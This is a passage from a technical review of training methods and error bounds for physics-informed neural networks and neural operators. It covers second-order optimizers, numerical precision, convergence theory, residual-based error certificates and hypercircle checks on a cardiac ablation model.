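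The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}J$ has $n^2$ entries, which limits the plain method to small networks. Jnini and Vella compute the same step from $JJ^{\mathsf T}$, whose size depends on the number of residuals. Their largest network has 12.8 million parameters, so $J^{\mathsf T}J$ would take about 1.3 petabytes in double precision, while $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ for, say, 5,000 residuals would take 0.2 gigabytes. They report final errors 10 to 1,000 times lower than those of first-order and quasi-Newton methods, the family that includes BFGS.

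SOAP stays closer to Adam, which scales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's scaling works best if the steep and flat directions of the loss coincide with individual parameters. SOAP uses running averages of the gradients to find better axes for each layer's weights, then applies Adam along those axes. Recent theory links SOAP to Newton's method and suggests that second-order information can also ease conflicts between loss terms. Shukla and colleagues tried Adam and SOAP on three equations, and the training loss fell quickly but unevenly with both. They show the errors only in plots of single solutions, which is not enough to rank the two optimizers.

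### Errors before and after

The largest improvements so far come from *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Webb, Jerad and Cartis, 2026). Its Gauss–Newton method, DSGNAR, reduces the number of both rows and columns in $J$. For one problem, it reduces $J$ from 49,152 residuals by 11,285 parameters to 4,000 by 4,000. It reduces the rows by summing residuals in random groups with random signs, which takes so little computation that the method can use far more collocation points than PINNs usually do. It reduces the columns by mixing the parameters with a random transform and keeping some of the results.

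DSGNAR also picks $\lambda$ in an unusual way. Most methods favour steps that reduce the loss by about as much as the optimizer's local model predicted. Webb and colleagues argue that early in training this leads to a poor minimum close to the starting point. In double precision, DSGNAR first aims for steps that achieve only about 7.5% of the predicted decrease. These steps are long and need little damping, and they take the network into a region where $\lambda$ can become extremely small. When $\lambda$ stops falling, the method raises its target to 50% and descends.

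For Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front, the first phase took about 260 iterations and reduced the error only a little. The second took about 70 and reduced it by roughly nine orders of magnitude.

The next table compares DSGNAR with the best earlier results that Webb and colleagues selected, all from 2025 and 2026. Several of these came from second-order methods, so the gains over Adam alone would be larger. The errors are relative to the size of the solution.

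| Problem | Earlier error | Earlier time (s) | DSGNAR error | DSGNAR time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,878 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 346 |
| Wave | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,772 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 635 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (waves in shallow water) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,412 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,210 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 130,222 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,227 |
| Poisson, ten dimensions | about 10⁻⁵ | about 8,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹² | 3,240 |
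| Navier–Stokes, driven cavity | 1.4 × 10⁻² | about 90 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 403 |

The run times are only roughly comparable, because Webb and colleagues copied the earlier ones from the original papers and left compilation time out of their own. The networks and collocation points also differ, so the gains are not all due to the optimizer. Webb and colleagues also overstate the gain on the ten-dimensional Poisson problem. They put it at more than eight orders of magnitude, but the figures above give about six. The larger gain is for a five-dimensional version.

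Even so, this accuracy shows that the networks have enough capacity for these problems. A network of 11,285 parameters can represent the Burgers solution with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. If training the same architecture on the same problem gives an error of 0.1%, almost none of it is approximation error.

The Burgers run ended with a training loss below 10⁻²⁹. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the final training loss is an upper limit on the optimization error in the loss, which is how far the loss is above its minimum. An engineer can read off this limit without knowing the solution.

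### Does single precision cause the classic failures?

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the well-known PINN failures reported by Krishnapriyan and colleagues to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Deep-learning software normally stores numbers in single precision (FP32), which keeps about seven significant digits, while double precision (FP64) keeps about sixteen. Xu and Liu's team used L-BFGS to train PINNs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on four problems where PINNs are known to fail. The error here is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the solution.

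| Problem | FP32 loss | FP32 error | FP64 loss | FP64 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 0.0133 | 69% | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| Reaction | 0.1991 | 98% | 0.000010 | 2.7% |
| Wave | 0.0174 | 27% | 0.000042 | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn (moving sharp interfaces) | 0.4703 | 97% | 0.000013 | 1.6% |

Their explanation concerns the L-BFGS stopping rule, which ends training when successive changes fall below a threshold they give as 10⁻⁷. In single precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, already above the threshold. For a weight near 10, the gap is about 10⁻⁶, so a change of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is lost to rounding. The optimizer then measures no change and stops, although the loss could still fall.

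Xu and colleagues supported this with a restart experiment. They took a convection network on which L-BFGS had stopped in single precision, switched it to double precision and continued training for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell slightly further and the error fell steeply. The optimizer reached a good solution without crossing a barrier of higher loss, although many researchers had assumed that one separates such failed networks from the true solution.

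Their other evidence is weaker. Training on the convection problem failed from all 2,000 random starting points they tried, which they take as a sign that the failures don't lie in separate basins of the loss. A large enough basin around a bad minimum could produce the same result. They also plot the loss around a solution and find one connected trough, but such a plot covers only a thin slice of a space with about half a million dimensions.

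The single-precision losses in two rows of the table, 0.1991 and 0.4703, are not near zero, unlike in the typical failure Xu and colleagues describe, where the loss is near zero but the error is large. The double-precision runs show that the same network can reach a loss of about 0.00001, so nearly all of the single-precision loss in those two rows is optimization error, and checking the loss would have revealed the problem.

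Limited precision and ill-conditioning are closely related explanations. In the sine example, an error in the fiftieth mode adds 6.25 million times as much to the loss as an equal error in the first. With 60 modes the factor would be 13 million, and because single precision resolves only about one part in 8 million, rounding could erase the first mode's contribution. Higher precision preserves such small contributions, and a second-order method is meant to remove the imbalance that makes them small.

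If that is right, good conditioning should allow accurate results in single precision, and Webb and colleagues report such results. In single precision, DSGNAR solved Burgers' equation with an error of 4.75 × 10⁻⁷, close to the limit of the format, in under ten seconds. It did about as well on a wave equation. They did not test the most famous failure, the convection problem with $\beta=50$, so there is no direct comparison on it. Still, single precision alone can't be the cause of PINN failure in general.

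The title *FP64 is All You Need* also overstates the case, because on the reaction problem four more elaborate architectures trained in single precision had lower errors than the plain network in double precision. Errors of 0.6% to 2.7% are also still far above the limit set by sixteen-digit arithmetic. Switching to double precision is still an easy check for anyone whose PINN has stalled under L-BFGS, because it needs no new method or architecture.

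### What theory guarantees

Until recently, most global convergence theorems for PINN training covered first-order methods. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2026) proves that with damped Newton or Gauss–Newton steps, the residual goes to zero as training continues, and that the network converges to the exact solution if the equation is stable in a suitable sense.

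The theorem needs strong assumptions. The equation is linear and second-order, the network has a single hidden layer, and a fixed factor built into the network makes it satisfy the boundary condition. The loss is an exact integral over the domain, which removes sampling error. Most importantly, the result holds in the overparameterized limit, in which the number of neurons goes to infinity first and the number of training steps afterwards. For a network of finite width, the theory shows only that training stays close to this limit over any fixed number of steps if the network is wide enough, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with 11,285 parameters will reach the solution.

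Because gradient descent has similar guarantees in the same limit, convergence alone doesn't explain why second-order methods do better. The rates do. In the limit, training acts on separate components of the residual, and under gradient descent each component shrinks at a speed proportional to a number $\mu$. With a damped second-order step, $\mu$ becomes

$$\frac{\mu}{\gamma+\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the damping. Suppose two components have $\mu=1$ and $\mu=10^{-6}$. Gradient descent handles the second a million times more slowly. With $\gamma=10^{-8}$, the two numbers become nearly 1 and 0.99, and both components vanish quickly. This agrees with the experience of Webb and colleagues that accuracy depends on getting the damping very low.

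However, there are infinitely many components, and their $\mu$ values come arbitrarily close to zero, so some still converge slowly whatever the damping. Riedl and colleagues therefore prove a fast rate for any fixed number of leading components but no common rate for all of them, so an engineer can't use the theorem to calculate how many steps a given accuracy requires.

Most of the equations in the DSGNAR table are nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The compression that makes DSGNAR computationally feasible also has no complete theory. Each of its two parts has known guarantees, but Webb and colleagues say these don't automatically carry over to the combination.

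### Which failures remain

Several techniques, including curriculum training, double precision and better second-order methods, now fix the classic failures on one-dimensional equations. On smooth problems such as the wave equation, the best optimizers have reduced the error to round-off level.

The driven cavity, a square box of fluid with a moving lid, is harder. DSGNAR could not bring the damping nearly as low there, and the error stayed at about 10⁻⁴. Webb and colleagues suspect that the cause is the PINN loss, which has to balance momentum, incompressibility and the boundary conditions. Their test used a Reynolds number of 100, which means slow, steady flow. Many engineering flows are turbulent, with Reynolds numbers in the millions, and these results give no evidence that PINNs can handle them.

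Long time spans cause a different problem. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Webb and colleagues divided time into sixteen intervals and started each one from the network's own solution at the end of the previous one. The equation is chaotic, so small errors grow. In later intervals the loss could keep falling while the error did not, because the network was solving the equation from a slightly wrong starting state, which better optimization within the interval can't correct.

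### Comparison with classical solvers

The DSGNAR table compares PINNs only with each other. An engineer choosing a method also wants to know whether a conventional solver would be more accurate for the same computing time. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that claimed machine learning beat a standard numerical method on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of 76 had used a weak baseline. In their view, a fair test compares machine learning with an efficient conventional method at either equal accuracy or equal run time.

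By that standard, classical methods are clearly better for the convection problem, though it is still a useful test of PINN training. Krishnapriyan and colleagues write its exact solution as a Fourier transform of the initial profile, a phase shift for each frequency, and an inverse transform. A computer can do this almost instantly, with errors near round-off for a smooth profile. The double-precision PINN of Xu and colleagues needs about 527,000 parameters and thousands of times more arithmetic to get within 0.6%.

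When a problem has no convenient exact solution, as with the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem, Webb and colleagues measure the PINN's error against the output of a traditional solver. This assumes that the solver is more accurate than the PINN. They don't report how long the reference solution took, but conventional codes normally solve one-dimensional equations of this kind quickly. The PINN needed almost an hour and a half on an NVIDIA H100, a high-end data-centre processor.

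Webb and colleagues say their results rival the precision of classical solvers, which is fair for several of the smooth problems. They also acknowledge that PINNs do not yet rival traditional methods in many areas, and they leave direct comparisons on practical problems for later work. For ordinary problems in one to three dimensions with a fully specified equation, there is so far no good evidence here that a PINN is more accurate than a classical solver for the same amount of computation.

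PINNs have the best prospects in high dimensions. A grid with 20 points along each of ten axes has about 10 trillion points, which rules out standard grid methods. Averaging over random paths avoids the grid, but the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of paths, so a relative error of 10⁻¹² would take on the order of 10²⁴ paths. DSGNAR came close to that accuracy in under an hour. The network in that test was separable, meaning it built the solution from functions of one variable each. Classical methods can exploit the same structure when the solution allows it, so a fair comparison would have to include one of them.

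## When a small residual implies a small solution error

An engineer can compute a PINN's residual without knowing the exact solution, so the residual is the natural candidate for an error estimate. But in a heat problem, for example, the residual is in degrees per second and the error is in degrees. The stability constant converts one into the other. It depends on the equation, the domain and how one measures both quantities.

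Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, argue that the only general way to get a guarantee is to check the finished network. They cite proofs that for some classes of optimization problem, even convex ones, no algorithm given only approximate input data can get closer to the minimum than a fixed distance. Those are worst cases, and PINN training often does much better, but a bound computed from the residual holds however the training went.

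### The Poisson equation on an interval

Take $-u''=f$ on an interval of length $L$, with fixed values of $u$ at both ends. This describes, for example, the steady temperature of a rod with a heat source $f$. Let $e=u_\theta-u$ be the error of the network and $r=-u_\theta''-f$ its residual. Subtracting the exact equation gives $-e''=r$. Suppose that $|r|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere and $|e|\le\delta$ at the two ends, and compare the error with the parabola

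$$w(x)=\delta+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,x(L-x).$$

Since $-w''=\varepsilon$, the second derivative of $w-e$ is $r-\varepsilon$, which is never positive. So $w-e$ is concave. It is also non-negative at both ends, and a concave function with that property is non-negative in between. Hence $e\le w$, and the same argument applied to $-e$ gives $-e\le w$. This is a simple case of the maximum principle. The parabola peaks in the middle, so

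$$|u_\theta-u|\le\frac{L^2}{8}\,\varepsilon+\delta.$$

If the boundary values are exact, a residual of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.00125 for $L=1$ and at most 0.125 for $L=10$. The constant in this bound is the smallest possible, because a residual equal to $\varepsilon$ everywhere produces exactly this parabola as its error.

A large residual doesn't prove a large error. A network that is wrong by $0.0001\sin(100\pi x)$ has a residual of almost 10, because differentiating twice multiplies the wave by about 99,000. The error bound is then 1.2, although the actual error is never more than 0.0001.

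Mukherjee and colleagues use the constant $R^2/2n$ for an $n$-dimensional domain that fits inside a ball of radius $R$. For the unit square this is again 1/8. They proved that one network's residual on the square is at most 0.0321 and its boundary error at most 0.000017, so its solution error is at most 0.00403. They compare this bound with a reference error of 0.0018 and conclude that it is not much too large. However, the reference error is itself a proved upper limit. When they measured similar networks at test points, on a heat equation in three dimensions, the largest errors were below 10⁻⁶. The bound could therefore be much more than twice the actual error.

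*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) applied the same reasoning to Fourier neural operators. In one dimension, the bound was 0.016 and the actual error 0.0031. On the square, the residual reached 2.9 and the bound was 0.37, about 76 times the actual error of 0.0049. The bound on the square was probably this loose because the residual changes sign many times there, so its effects largely cancel, while the bound must also hold for a residual that has the same sign everywhere.

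### An equation close to resonance

The Helmholtz equation, $-u''-\kappa^2u=f$, describes waves of a single frequency. Let the domain be $[0,1)$ with periodic boundary conditions. An error of $A\cos(2\pi kx)$ leaves a residual of

$$\left[(2\pi k)^2-\kappa^2\right]A\cos(2\pi kx),$$

so the error in each mode is the residual in that mode divided by the bracket. For a wavenumber $\kappa$ of 6.28, the bracket for the first mode is $39.478-39.438=0.040$. Dividing by it amplifies the residual 25 times. A residual of 0.01 can therefore mean an error of 0.25, which is 200 times what the Poisson equation allows on an interval of the same length. All the other modes shrink the residual, by a factor of 39 or more. At $\kappa=2\pi$ the bracket is zero, and an engineer could add any multiple of $\cos 2\pi x$ to the network without changing the residual at all.

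Hsiang and colleagues used a Helmholtz problem close to resonance as a stress test. The largest residual was 0.28, which gave a bound of 18.03 on the solution error. The actual error was 0.0007, about 26,000 times smaller than the bound. They attribute the gap to the worst-case stability formula, because they knew the residual to within a fraction of a percent. Most of the residual presumably lies in high modes, where even a tiny solution error produces a large residual.

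An engineer can recover much of this loss by also measuring how much each mode contributes to the residual. With $\kappa=6.28$, suppose the root-mean-square residual is 0.01 but the first mode contributes only 0.0001 of it. The first mode then adds at most 0.0025 to the root-mean-square error and the other modes together add at most 0.0003, so the bound drops from 0.25 to less than 0.003. This requires a linear equation on a domain whose modes can be written down.

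### Errors that grow with time

For an equation that evolves in time, a residual made early can keep affecting the solution later. Consider $y'=F(y)$, and suppose that $F$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, meaning that $|F(a)-F(b)|\le K|a-b|$ for all $a$ and $b$. Let the network start with an error of at most $\delta$ and leave a residual of at most $\varepsilon$. Integrating the difference between the two equations gives

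$$|e(t)|\le E(t)=\delta+\int_0^t\big(K|e(s)|+\varepsilon\big)\,ds.$$

The right-hand side $E$ satisfies $E'\le KE+\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $e^{-Kt}$ turns this into a statement about the derivative of $Ee^{-Kt}$, and integrating from 0 to $T$ gives the Gronwall bound:

$$|e(T)|\le\delta\,e^{KT}+\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{KT}-1}{K}.$$

With $K=1$, a residual of 0.001 and no initial error, the bound is 0.0017 at time 1, 0.15 at time 5 and about 22 at time 10.

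Whether the error grows like this depends on the equation. It does for $y'=y$ with a constant residual. The equation $y'=-y$ has the same Lipschitz constant, but its solutions move closer together over time, so the error never exceeds 0.001. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap between two solutions can change, but it doesn't indicate whether the gap grows or shrinks.

Mukherjee and colleagues say that the plain Gronwall bound is useless except over very short times. A Lipschitz constant of 5 over two units of time gives a factor of $e^{10}$. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they therefore worked through short time intervals, with a separate Lipschitz estimate for each pair of variables on each interval. Over one unit of time, the bound for the worse of the two variables was 0.017 in the mildest case and 0.23 in the stiffest. The network's errors were about 0.0003 and 0.0012, respectively.

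A better proof can keep the direction. The Allen–Cahn equation, $u_t=\nu u_{xx}+\rho(u-u^3)$, has a cubic term that always pulls two solutions together, and diffusion does the same. Mukherjee and colleagues drop both from the estimate and are left with growth at rate $\rho$. With $\rho=1$ over one unit of time, an initial error of 0.00066 and a residual of 0.0228 give a bound of 0.041, about twice the error they measured against a conventional solver. (Their table prints those two inputs in each other's columns, but only this order reproduces the bound.)

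The heat equation $u_t=u_{xx}+f$ on an interval has an even more favorable error bound. The parabola $w$ from the Poisson proof stays above the error at all times, provided $\delta$ also covers the initial error. On a unit interval, a residual of 0.001 therefore adds at most 0.000125 to the error, however long the simulation runs.

Semigroup theory does this systematically for linear equations. The error at time $t$ is the sum of what remains of the initial error and what remains of the residual from each earlier moment. If the equation damps every state at least as fast as $e^{-\omega t}$, the effect of old residuals decays, and a root-mean-square residual of $\varepsilon$ can cause an error of at most $\varepsilon/\omega$. For the heat equation above, $\omega=\pi^2$. Hillebrecht and Unger built their 2025 error bounds for PINNs on this theory. According to Haugen and colleagues, those bounds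 rely on assumptions in the steps that integrate the residual numerically, where rigorous integration methods could help.

Nonlinear equations raise another difficulty, because the stability constant can depend on the solution. For Burgers' equation with periodic boundaries, multiplying the equation for the error by the error and integrating over space gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|\le\frac{m}{2}\|e\|+\|r\|,$$

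where $m$ is the steepest downward slope of the exact solution. Nobody knows that slope in advance. But the algebra works equally well if $m$ is the steepest downward slope of the network, which an engineer can compute. Mishra and Molinaro's estimates, published in 2023, link a PINN's residual to its solution error for several kinds of equation, under assumptions about stability and training. Mukherjee and colleagues note that these estimates involve the unknown solution, so they explain why PINNs can work but don't yield a number for a given network.

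Even a computable slope may not give a useful bound. At a viscosity of 0.01, a front that falls from 1 to −1 has a slope of about 50. The bound then grows exponentially at a rate of 25, or by a factor of 70 billion in one unit of time. In chaotic systems, the errors themselves also grow exponentially. Hsiang and colleagues bounded the residual of an operator for the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation over 25 repeated predictions, but they did not bound its solution error because the stability factor would have made that bound meaningless. Learned world models are subject to the same kind of growth when their predictions become their next inputs.

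### Choosing the norm

A norm measures the size of a function, for example by its largest absolute value or its root-mean-square value. PINN training normally minimizes the mean square of the residual, but the Poisson and Gronwall bounds above require its largest absolute value, which can be large even when the mean square is small.

For the Poisson equation in one dimension, a narrow spike in the residual has little effect on the solution, but in ten dimensions the effect can be large. Suppose the residual is zero except for a spike of height 100 and radius 0.1 at the centre of a ten-dimensional unit cube. The root-mean-square residual is only 0.0016, but the solution error at the centre is about 0.06. Halving the radius and quadrupling the height reduces the root-mean-square residual to 0.0002 and leaves the error at the centre the same. This can be repeated indefinitely, so no constant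 multiple of the root-mean-square residual can bound the error at a point.

Chuwei Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small value of the usual squared loss does not guarantee an accurate solution for a broad class of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which come from optimal control. For these equations, the loss has to give large residuals more weight. They recommend training against the largest residual.

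The best norm can also be weaker than the mean square. For the Poisson equation with exact boundary values, define the dual norm of the residual as

$$\|r\|_*=\max_v\int_0^L r\,v\,dx,$$

where $v$ ranges over the functions that vanish at both ends and satisfy $\int_0^L(v')^2dx=1$. Replacing $r$ by $-e''$ and integrating by parts turns the integral into $\int e'v'\,dx$, which is largest when $v'$ is proportional to $e'$. The dual norm of the residual therefore equals $\left(\int(e')^2dx\right)^{1/2}$, the size of the error in the slope. This is an equality, so nothing is lost to a worst case. On a unit interval, half the dual norm also bounds the largest error in $u$.

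For a residual of $0.01\sin(50\pi x)$, the maximum-principle bound is 0.00125, half the dual norm is 0.000023, and the actual error is 0.0000004. The dual norm gives a tighter bound because it gives little weight to rapid oscillations, which also have little effect on the solution. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) measured the residual in the dual norm that belongs to the equation. But finding the best $v$ means solving $-v''=r$, up to scaling. That is the same kind of problem the network was supposed to solve, so a practical method needs an upper bound that takes less computation.

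The norm also determines what the guarantee covers. For the heat equation, Haugen and colleagues bound the mean-square error at every moment if they measure the initial mismatch by its mean square. If they also include the mismatch in slope, they get a stronger bound on the solution. They also want the residual to be small whenever the network is close to the solution in a strong enough norm, one that includes derivatives. Without that property, a check could keep rejecting networks that have become accurate.

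Two valid proofs can give different error bounds for the same network. Mukherjee and colleagues used the maximum principle to bound the largest error of a heat-equation network by 0.00345. Their proof for the mean-square error gave a looser bound of 0.00745, even though the mean-square error on a unit interval can't exceed the largest error. Averaging the residual over the domain instead of using its worst value lowered the mean-square bound to 0.00363.

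### Between the training points

All these bounds require the residual over the whole domain, but training evaluates it only at collocation points. Mukherjee and colleagues built functions that are zero at every such point and close to 1 in between, and these are more damaging in a differential equation. Suppose the equation is $y'=0$ with $y(0)=0$, whose solution is zero, and the network's residual is their function with ten intervals. The residual is zero at all eleven collocation points, but the network's solution at time 1 is the integral of the residual, which is 0.99.

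Their remedy is to keep the networks in a compact set of functions, which is roughly a set whose members can't become arbitrarily large or steep. In their main theorem, they add two penalties to the training error. One applies when the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds a fixed limit, and the other applies when the network departs from a chosen value at one point. If the penalized error goes to zero as the collocation points fill the domain, the networks converge to the solution everywhere. The original counterexample has slopes of 1,024 with ten intervals and over a million with twenty, so any fixed Lipschitz limit eventually excludes it. A companion theorem covers random collocation points.

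The theorem assumes, however, that a small change in the function causes only a small change in the residual. Differentiation breaks this assumption, since a tiny ripple can have a large slope. In the example with $y'=0$, the network gives a wrong answer close to $y=t$, but its slope never exceeds 1 and the penalty never applies. Excluding this answer requires a limit on how fast $y'$ changes. For a second-order equation, the limit has to apply to the second derivatives.

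Mukherjee and colleagues checked the compactness condition on networks for the three-dimensional heat equation. Their upper estimates of the Lipschitz constant fell from 5,357 at a width of 800 neurons to 198 at 6,400, so the wider networks at least did not become steeper. But these estimates only limit how fast the network's values change. They don't limit its second derivatives, which the residual depends on.

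For a finite number of points, the useful version is quantitative. If the residual changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and no place in the domain is farther than $d$ from a sampled point, then

$$\text{solution error}\le C\left(\text{largest sampled residual}+M\,d\right),$$

where $C$ is the stability constant and the boundary values are exact. On a unit interval with samples every 0.01, $d$ is 0.005. If the largest sampled residual is 0.001 and $M=2$, the residual is at most 0.011 everywhere and the Poisson bound gives an error of at most 0.0014. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take about $10^{20}$ points, so this approach is practical only when there are few dimensions.

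## Error bounds computed from a single output

Values at sampled points can't rule out a spike in the residual between them, so proving that the residual is small everywhere requires the network's weights. For some equations, an engineer can instead compute an error bound from the fields the network returns, without using its weights. The bound holds regardless of how the fields were produced. William Prager and John Synge published the underlying theorem in 1947 for problems in elasticity.

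### The hypercircle

Take a body that conducts electricity, with a conductivity $\sigma$ that may vary from place to place. Electrodes hold parts of its surface at fixed voltages, and insulation covers the rest. The exact potential $u$ has the right voltages at the electrodes, and its current $\sigma\nabla u$ (leaving out the usual minus sign) conserves charge and never crosses the insulation. Meeting all these requirements at once means solving the problem, but it is easy to meet some of them. Let $v$ be any potential with the right electrode voltages, and let $F$ be any current that conserves charge and doesn't cross the insulation. Measure the size of a current by $\|X\|^2=\int|X|^2/\sigma$, which is the power it turns into heat. The gap between the two guesses is $\eta=\|F-\sigma\nabla v\|$, and it satisfies

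$$\eta^2=\|\sigma\nabla(v-u)\|^2+\|F-\sigma\nabla u\|^2.$$

The right side adds the squared errors of $v$ and $F$, which nobody knows. The gap itself contains only known fields.

The proof splits $\sigma\nabla v-F$ into the two errors and expands the square, which gives a cross term, $2\int\nabla(v-u)\cdot(\sigma\nabla u-F)$. Integrating by parts moves the derivative onto $\sigma\nabla u-F$, whose divergence is zero. The surface term is also zero, because $v-u$ is zero on the electrodes and no current crosses the insulation. The two errors are therefore orthogonal, and the formula is Pythagoras' theorem.

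No stability constant appears. *A posteriori error estimates and adaptivity for locally conservative methods* (2025) points out that the combined error of the two fields can be computed rather than estimated. A large gap therefore proves that at least one field is wrong by $\eta/\sqrt2$ or more, but it doesn't show which one.

The same two guesses enclose the conductance $G$, the total current per volt. If $V$ is the voltage between the electrodes and $\Phi$ the total current that $F$ carries, then

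$$\frac{\Phi^2}{\|F\|^2}\le G\le\frac{\|\sigma\nabla v\|^2}{V^2}.$$

The upper bound holds because an error in $v$ can only increase the power. The lower bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $\int F\cdot\nabla u=V\Phi$.

Suppose a square plate of unit side and thickness consists of four quarters with conductivities 1 and 3, arranged like a chessboard. One volt is applied between the left and right edges, and the other two edges are insulated. A potential that rises evenly from left to right gives a power of 2, the average conductivity, so $G\le2$. A current that runs straight across with density 1.5 has $\Phi=1.5$ and $\|F\|^2=1.5$, so $G\ge1.5$. The exact conductance is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. Here $\eta^2=0.5$, which is the width of the interval between the two bounds.

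Bounds on the field in a small region are looser. The exact current lies on a sphere that has $\sigma\nabla v$ and $F$ at opposite ends of a diameter, hence the name hypercircle. The current's size within any region therefore differs by at most $\eta/2$ from that of the midpoint between the two guesses. This bound allows for the whole gap coming from that one region, and it shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$, whereas the conductance interval shrinks like $\eta^2$.

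### The certificate against a grid study

Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, built a checker on this theorem for a catheter that destroys heart tissue with a strong electric field. The solver outputs $v$ and $F$ as a certificate. The checker compares their boundary values with a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and voltages, and computes the bounds with arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. For one electrode touching heart muscle, the impedance, $1/G$, lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms.

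The exact field is infinite where the electrode meets its insulating shaft, which makes the problem a hard test for a grid study. On grids whose spacing narrows to 1 nanometre at the corners, the grid study did better than the certificate on local fields. In two small tiles of tissue, the GCI gave bands of about ±0.00001%, while the certified intervals were ±0.3% and ±7%. On uniform grids, the field in the tile at the electrode's edge changed more with each refinement instead of less. An engineer who ignored this warning and applied the GCI would report 5,690 to 5,727 V/cm, although the true value is between 5,664 and 5,675. The certified interval from the same grid was 3,306 to 8,027, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use.

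A grid study has another limit, which better grids can't remove. It compares a solver only with itself, so a program that solves the wrong equations can pass. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, made five one-line changes to a correct program, whose true answer is 93.95 ohms:

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | rejected |
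| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | rejected |
| Conductivities of blood and tissue swapped | 136.7 | refuted |
| Weight for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | refuted |
| Factor 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | refuted |

All five converged under refinement, with each step changing the impedance by less than half as much as the step before. The checker rejected two because their potentials had the wrong boundary values, and refuted the other three because their reported impedance lay outside the certified interval. The insulated top boundary is the most worrying case because its error is 0.2%, which an engineer would hardly notice.

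But these programs returned only a potential, so a separate routine computed the current, which took about as much computation as solving the problem again. That current gave the upper limit of 93.98 ohms, which was enough to refute the results from the programs with swapped conductivities and a missing 2π. Even a potential of zero everywhere away from the boundary gave an upper limit correct to four decimals. For these two bugs, the test was therefore close to comparing a faulty program with a second, correct one. In Dovelos's other preprint, the solver with swapped conductivities supplied its own current, and the interval widened to 88.6–220.9 ohms. The checker could then neither refute nor confirm the reported value.

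Code verification might also catch several of these bugs, but it may miss a mistake in setting up one run, such as the wrong condition on the top boundary.

### Reduced-basis networks

A neural network can supply both fields itself. Dovelos took 17 solver solutions for different blood-to-tissue conductivity ratios and extracted six basic shapes for each field. A small network learned how much of each shape to use for a given ratio. A similar network, trained on 64 solutions with twelve shapes per field, also took the electrode's length as input. The software sets the boundary values exactly and derives the current from a function that guarantees conservation of charge, so every prediction is a valid certificate.

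In 18 tests inside the training range, the certified impedance intervals were at most 0.0021% wide. In 14 tests outside it, with conductivity ratios as low as 0.7 and as high as 10, they were 0.3% to 25% wide. All 32 intervals contained the true value. An engineer can therefore see from the width that a prediction has become less reliable, without knowing where the training range ends.

The simpler network also predicted the impedance directly. This prediction was off by up to 0.9% inside the range and by 19% to 140% outside, and the checker refuted it in every test. The predicted fields were much more accurate, so an engineer should calculate the impedance from them.

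The network makes a prediction in about a millisecond, but checking it takes about a second. The finite-element package FEniCSx solved for both fields on the same grid in 3.8 seconds, so with the check included, the network is only about 3.5 times faster than an ordinary solver.

The problem also may not need a network. Certified reduced-basis methods, which engineers have used since well before neural surrogates became common, start from similar shapes but find the amount of each by solving the original equations restricted to those shapes, and they compute an error bound in the process. Dovelos notes that finding the amounts of the twelve shapes this way would also produce a certificate. For a linear problem like this one, the method gives the potential with the smallest energy error the shapes allow, so a network using the same shapes can at best match that error.

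### Why small errors gave useless bounds

Dovelos also trained a Fourier neural operator on the same 64 solutions to predict both fields at every grid point. On a test inside the training range, with 1 volt on the electrode, the median error in the potential was 0.36 millivolts and the largest was 9 millivolts. Yet the certified impedance intervals were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

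The reason is that power depends on differences in potential between neighbouring points. The grid narrows to 1 nanometre near the electrode's corners, and its lines run across the whole domain, so more than 9,000 cells are thinner than 10 nanometres. If the potential errors on two sides of a 1-nanometre cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, they create a false field of 100,000 V/m. For comparison, the field that kills tissue is 70 V/m when scaled down to 1 volt on the electrode.

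For a cell of thickness $h$ and area $A$, a difference of $\delta$ between the errors on its two sides creates a false field of $\delta/h$ in a volume of $hA$. The false power is therefore about

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\delta}{h}\right)^2hA=\frac{\sigma\delta^2A}{h}.$$

If the error at the grid points stays the same, thinning the cell from a millimetre to a nanometre multiplies the error bound by a million. The reduced-basis networks avoid this because the shapes they combine come from real solutions, which vary smoothly across thin cells. A network that predicts every point freely is not restricted to smooth variation.

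Training the operator on the energy of its errors narrowed the intervals about tenfold. Projecting the original operator's predictions onto the twelve shapes narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, which is still too wide to help. The operators were untuned and were trained on few examples, so better ones may do well. A grid without long thin cells might also help, but a uniform grid with a spacing of 0.2 millimetres was too coarse to resolve the field at the electrode's edge, so even the correct solution on that grid had useless bounds after it was transferred to the checker's grid.

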